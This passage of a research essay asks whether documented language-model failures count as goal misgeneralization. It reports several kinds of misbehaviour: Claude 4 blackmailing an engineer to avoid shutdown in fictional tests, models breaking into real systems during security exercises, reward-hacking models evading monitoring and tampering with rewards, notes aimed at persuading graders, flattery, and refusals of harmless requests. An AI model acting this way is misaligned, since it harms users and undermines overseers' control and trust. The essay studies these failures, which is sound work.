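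Under Shah's definition, a goal description only has to fit the system's behavior well, since the definition makes no claim about the system's internal goals. Several descriptions may fit, but the choice between them often doesn't matter. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both differ from "get the coin", so the CoinRun agent misgeneralized under either. The choice does matter when one plausible description matches what training rewarded. For InstructGPT, "be informative even when harmful" suggests misgeneralization, but "do what the user asks" may describe the rewarded goal. Investigators should therefore list the rival descriptions and find situations where they predict different behavior.

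A standard can also be too loose, counting every generalization error as goal misgeneralization. After any mistake, an observer can invent a goal that the mistake served. In the workbook by Shah and Krakovna, Krakovna's quiz includes a case in which a user asks GPT-3 to repeat an odd, specially generated piece of text and it returns something else. Saying that GPT-3's goal was to avoid repeating the text would only restate the error. Investigators should therefore name the goal first and then use it to predict the system's behavior in new situations. The goal helps explain the behavior only if it predicts better than "it makes mistakes here" does.

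### Four verdicts

Requiring a yes or no would force investigators to guess about cases like InstructGPT. Four verdicts allow them to use partial evidence without overstating it:

- **Established.** Direct evidence supports all seven items. For the feedback, this means the actual ratings or rewards, or a representative sample of them.
- **Probable.** The system is in real use, there is good evidence for each of the three items in the definition, and ordinary training plausibly explains the correlation. Retraining results or records of failures in ordinary use may be missing.
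- **Undecided.** At least one item in the definition could reasonably go either way.
- **Another kind of failure.** The evidence contradicts an item in the definition, so the case is specification gaming or a capability failure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that belongs in the last group. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. The evaluators had rewarded persuasive wrong answers, so the feedback was incorrect.

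It is undecided whether InstructGPT's shoplifting answer is a case of goal misgeneralization, and the published evidence leans toward specification gaming. OpenAI could probably reach a firmer verdict with little work if it still has the records. It could search the training prompts for harmful requests and count how often labelers ranked a refusal above a detailed answer. If it found many such comparisons and the refusals usually won, goal misgeneralization would become probable. If the detailed answers usually won, it would be specification gaming. If it found almost no such comparisons, the feedback would be correct, as the definition requires, only in the narrow sense that nobody had given any on the matter.

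## Candidate cases in deployed language models

Since InstructGPT, developers have published explanations of several odd behaviors in their language models, sometimes with measurements from training. None of the cases below fully meets the standard for a deployed system, but some come closer than InstructGPT did. OpenAI's explanation of its models' habit of mentioning goblins is the most detailed.

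### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had encountered a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common.

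This did not seem especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and a second analysis found most of them in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore

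(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Some of this happened because the prompt told the model to use language playfully. But OpenAI also found a cause in training. It compared outputs for the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned them higher.

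OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. A figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 of them favoring creatures. If the datasets were independent and the reward had no bias toward or against creatures, 16 or more of the 21 would favor them only about 1.3 percent of the time. The bias was probably real, but OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from others, so a chance result is somewhat more plausible than it would be otherwise.

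### What the reward caused and what spread

The goblins in Nerdy answers are clearly a case of specification gaming. The training signal gave extra reward for mentioning creatures, which OpenAI had not intended, and the model mentioned them more often. The case is mild because the personality was meant to produce roughly this kind of whimsical metaphor.

The goblins in answers without the Nerdy prompt are more interesting, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same relative proportion without it. Suppose the designers wanted the model to be whimsical only when the user had chosen Nerdy. A model that was always whimsical would have received just as much reward, since every scored example included the prompt. Any conversation without the prompt is then a separating situation. Such conversations produced 97.5 percent of ChatGPT's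 responses, so nobody had to construct one.

However, "nearly the same relative proportion" can make the spread seem larger than it is. Suppose goblin mentions rose from 39 to 78 per thousand answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.5 to 1 per thousand in other answers. These rates are invented but keep the 78-fold difference. Both doubled, but the Nerdy rate rose by 39 per thousand and the other rate by 0.5. In absolute terms, the model would have learned fairly well to associate goblins with the Nerdy prompt.

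Goblins could also reach ordinary answers without any generalization, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in outputs, some of those outputs became fine-tuning examples, and the examples made the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

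The arithmetic shows how easily this route could be mistaken for a habit that spread by itself. Suppose that 2.5 percent of the reused answers came from Nerdy conversations, and that somebody had removed the personality prompt from them. A new model that imitated these examples perfectly would mention goblins in ordinary conversations at

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 78 ≈ 2.9

times the old ordinary rate. Goblins would nearly triple because the examples taught the model to mention them there. If the reused answers kept their prompts, perfect imitation would only reproduce the old rates, and any further growth would need another cause, such as a selection process that favored lively answers. OpenAI doesn't say which of these happened.

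GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training started before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have received the faulty reward as well as the goblin-filled examples. The examples alone made its feedback partly wrong, so GPT-5.5 is not a clean case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI reports no similar search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, so their goblin mentions may have spread partly through generalization and partly through reuse.

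### Whether a verbal habit is a goal

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A behavior that fits this definition well is closer to a habit than to a goal.

The frequency of goblin mentions also falls far short of the near-optimal performance that Shah's definition requires. A model that aimed to mention goblins could easily do so in every answer. Even if Nerdy answers had averaged one mention each, the 78-fold difference would imply only about one mention per 78 answers elsewhere.

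OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding agent, by adding an instruction that Willison (2026) quotes. It forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Under this instruction, a system that was pursuing goblins might steer conversations toward topics where they were relevant, but there are no reports of this. The model also wrote most of its answers without goblins, so the habit was not due to a lack of ability.

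"Be playful" is a more plausible goal. It would explain why raccoons and pigeons appeared alongside the goblins, and a model can be playful in many ways that suit the conversation. Researchers could test this by checking whether puns and jokes without creatures became more common in ordinary answers at the same time. If only the creatures increased, "habit" is the better description. OpenAI's published figures are counts of particular words, which, as Wu and colleagues point out, measure only surface language.

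### Doubts about OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favored creatures. One commenter in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online discussion of the episode, points out that fantasy creatures are a standard part of old hacker slang. If the reward came from a model that had learned what nerdy writing looks like, that model may have picked up the same association, and the reward itself would then have been following a cue. Another commenter blames a fault in the Codex software, but that would not explain why the goblins were concentrated in one ChatGPT personality.

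The parallel growth with and without the prompt is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both rates would also have grown in proportion if something else in training had made the model mention creatures more often and the Nerdy prompt had multiplied that tendency. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. If it began before the Nerdy training, the reward can only have amplified it.

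OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. The drop confirms that the mentions came mostly from that personality, but it doesn't show what caused them. If Nerdy users switched to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, mentions would fall by about two thirds whatever the original cause.

The later repairs have a similar weakness as evidence. OpenAI both removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, we won't know how much each change contributed. Four training runs, one for each combination of reward and filtering, would separate the two effects, but few companies would pay for that to explain a harmless quirk.

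The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* accepts OpenAI's account and classifies the whole episode as specification gaming that spread beyond its original setting, with no agent or strategy involved. This classification seems right for the Nerdy answers and for GPT-5.5. For the earlier models' ordinary answers, the case is undecided but leans away from goal misgeneralization, because what spread looks like a habit. The essay also points out that a gradual change in how a model frames ambiguous questions, or in how often it uses a tool, would be much harder to notice than the word "goblin", which anyone can search for.

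### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage bad ideas. According to Lambert's lecture slides, which accompany a textbook on training from human feedback, OpenAI had tuned the update on users' thumbs-up ratings. Neither offline tests nor A/B tests with users had caught the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

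Flattery is a better candidate for a goal than goblins are. To flatter users, a model has to find something to praise in each new business plan or poem, and "win the user's approval" describes that behavior well. But the feedback probably rewarded flattery, which weakens the case for calling it goal misgeneralization.

Wu and colleagues review the evidence that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and that training on such ratings could make models less truthful. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice, so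 a thumbs-up from such a user directly rewards flattery.

GPT-4o's flattery was therefore almost certainly specification gaming. It would be goal misgeneralization only if users had given thumbs-ups mainly to deserved praise and the model had extended that praise to undeserved cases, which is hard to believe given how people rate validation.

One experiment in the same review comes closer to goal misgeneralization. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models made more errors on consequential tasks, by 10 to 30 percentage points, and affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a general loss of ability does not explain the errors. If the warm training answers were accurate, the feedback had not rewarded the errors. But the researchers produced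 the warmth on purpose, so this would be a constructed case. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o's update went wrong in the same way.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request sounds violent. Such refusals fit the pattern of goal misgeneralization better than the goblin or flattery cases do. Requests that deserve a refusal often contain alarming words, so a model that refuses whatever sounds dangerous would earn nearly the same reward in safety training as one that refuses what is dangerous. The two models would behave differently when programmers, nurses and crime novelists use alarming words in their ordinary work. If the chatbot helps after the user rephrases the question, it was already capable of helping.

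Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a related measurement on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

Guessing between two options gives about 50 percent, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model could no longer find the right answers or was avoiding them. When the researchers suppressed a single feature inside the model associated with refusal, accuracy rose to 93 percent. The model had evidently been able to answer most of the questions, but the language about harm had interfered.

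However, a user who announces a harmful purpose gives the model a reason for caution, unlike a programmer who wants to kill a program. The 48.1 percent is therefore not a rate of mistaken refusals. It does show that language about harm can keep a model from using an ability it has, which is one of the requirements for a misgeneralized refusal.

As with InstructGPT, it is unclear what the feedback rewarded, because raters who were told to be careful may have preferred some refusals of harmless requests. The answer could differ between models, so this kind of failure is best classified as undecided in general.

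### Cheating that spread to other tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks taken from the company's real training also began to misbehave more broadly. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat and had selected tasks they knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later, similar experiment on a larger model. Researchers trained the model on 80 real training environments that had either rewarded cheating in an earlier training run or been found by reviewers to allow it. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it was willing to attack computer systems outside its task, tamper with its own reward and evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same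 degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

The flaws in these environments occurred naturally, but researchers grouped the flawed environments together. In a spring 2026 review of its production environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent for problems including rewarded cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. An ordinary training run would therefore contain some flawed environments among many sound ones. Training on 80 flawed environments shows what effects the flaws can have, but those effects might be much smaller if only a few percent of the environments in a run were flawed.

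Both experiments belong under specification gaming because the training reward reinforced cheating. The later misbehavior did involve generalization to new situations, but it started from wrong feedback. This distinction matters for prevention, though perhaps not for assessing the danger. Correcting the reward would remove the source of this problem, but it would not help with an assistant that had learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

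### Notes to an absent reviewer

The same 2026 account contains a stronger candidate. In February 2026, while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some training prompts did mention one, and Anthropic describes the notes as an undesirable generalization from those prompts.

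In this case, the correlation arose in ordinary training and the failure appeared on ordinary tasks. An earlier version of the model did the work without writing such notes. Anthropic also came close to the most informative kind of retraining. It discarded three days of training to return to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behavior, then changed the environments and resumed. It doesn't report how often the notes appeared afterwards, so the outcome of this accidental experiment is unclear.

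The definition requires correct feedback and a learned goal, and both are doubtful here. If a task has a reviewer, a note to them may be helpful, or it may be an attempt to talk the grader into a higher score. Anthropic lists the notes among signs that the model was gaming its rewards, which suggests that at least some of the feedback was wrong. The model may have learned the goal of persuading whoever is grading, which would be worrying, or it may just have a habit of starting comments with "Note to reviewer", like the goblins. Anthropic could tell the two apart by checking whether the content of the notes changed with the weaknesses of each answer.

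This case is undecided, and it could not count as probable under the standard anyway, because Anthropic caught the behavior before the model was in use. A developer could easily have corrected this kind of behavior without telling anyone.

### Break-ins during security exercises

The most serious incidents of 2026 are harder to connect to training. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while doing cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

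These may be cases of goal misgeneralization, in which the models learned to attack whatever they could reach instead of only what they were allowed to attack. Both goals lead to the same behavior in a properly sealed exercise, where a model may attack every system it can reach, until someone leaves a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7's behavior roughly fits this explanation. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network.

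Other evidence fits less well. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so permission still affected its behavior. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation and stopped only when the evidence to the contrary was unambiguous. Anthropic looked for the source of this biased reasoning in training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on. One would expect an increase if the rewards had directly encouraged it.

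These incidents are undecided as cases of goal misgeneralization, but they have something that most cases lack, which is a denominator. In fact they have several:

- Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents, made up of six runs, or about one run in 23,500.
- A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the seven runs behind all four incidents and nothing else as severe, or about one run in 69 million.
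- In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time.

All of these figures are correct, and they describe the same failure. The failure was rare in the transcripts, probably because the situation that provokes it was rare. Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to conduct a cyberattack.

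Some milder incidents happened closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. These had minimal effects. The goal in the second kind of case could naturally be described as "finish the task whatever the restrictions", but we can't classify the case without knowing whether training had rewarded getting around such limits.

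### Good behavior that stayed in the chat window

The candidate closest to meeting the standard is a failure of safety training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where the models could act on their own through software tools. Some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the reasons in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

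The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior and concluded that it mostly had not. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so safe behavior had almost always been paired with the chat format. The researchers think that when the format changed, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet text of its first training, including science fiction about dangerous AI systems. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

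Their retraining experiments support this explanation. In one, they added tool definitions to the safety training environments and varied the system prompts more, without changing what the users asked for. The tools were of no use for these requests, but misbehavior in the dilemmas fell substantially. This comes close to breaking the correlation while leaving the feedback unchanged, although the experiment made both changes at once.

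Claude 4 was in real use, and the correlation came from ordinary training. The feedback seems to have been correct for the cases it covered, although Kutasov and colleagues infer this from how the behavior changed in training rather than from a check of the individual ratings. The evidence for a goal is weakest. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such dilemmas, which also included sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A system whose goal was to survive, or to complete its assignment at any cost, should have acted on it more consistently. The model may instead have been continuing a dramatic story the way it expected such stories to go. The dilemmas were also fictional and purpose-built, so they don't show that the failure occurs in ordinary use. The case is undecided, but stronger evidence of a goal would make it probable.

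Kutasov and colleagues also found that corrective training can generalize as narrowly as the original training. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Using examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the test dilemmas and better in the audits.

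A developer who had trained a model only on imitations of the test would have seen a good result and learned little about the model's behavior elsewhere. This happened to some extent with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

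OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for models trained on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The choice of documents affected behavior in situations like those in the documents, but not in chat tests or tests in which the model acted through tools.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems, neither of which resembled the test. The contrast with OpenAI's result may come from the training data, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the quality and variety of the examples mattered a great deal.

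Narrow training doesn't necessarily give a model a wrong goal, because the model may do something harmless or incoherent where its training had a gap. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine models' internal workings to understand why they misbehave and to anticipate how training will shape them, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such work might also help show whether a model's behavior comes from a goal, a habit or a story.

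### Verdicts

None of these cases is established or even probable under the standard. In the table, "another kind" means another kind of failure, which is always specification gaming.

| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Is there a nameable goal? | Who arranged the revealing situation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in Nerdy answers | No, the reward favored creatures | Probably a habit | Nobody | Another kind |
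| Goblins in other answers, up to GPT-5.4 | Unclear, because of reused outputs | Probably a habit | Nobody | Undecided, leaning against |
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | No, its training examples contained them | Probably a habit | Nobody | Another kind |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Almost certainly not | Yes, winning approval | Nobody | Another kind |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Unknown, and may differ between models | Plausibly, avoiding what sounds dangerous | Nobody | Undecided |
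| Models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiments | No, the reward paid for cheating | Yes, high scores | Researchers | Another kind |
| Notes to an absent reviewer | Doubtful | Unclear | Nobody | Undecided |
| Break-ins during security exercises | Unknown | Yes, finishing the exercise | Nobody, it was a misconfiguration | Undecided |
| Claude 4 in fictional dilemmas | Apparently, in the chats it covered | Plausibly, but the behavior was inconsistent | Researchers | Undecided, close to probable |
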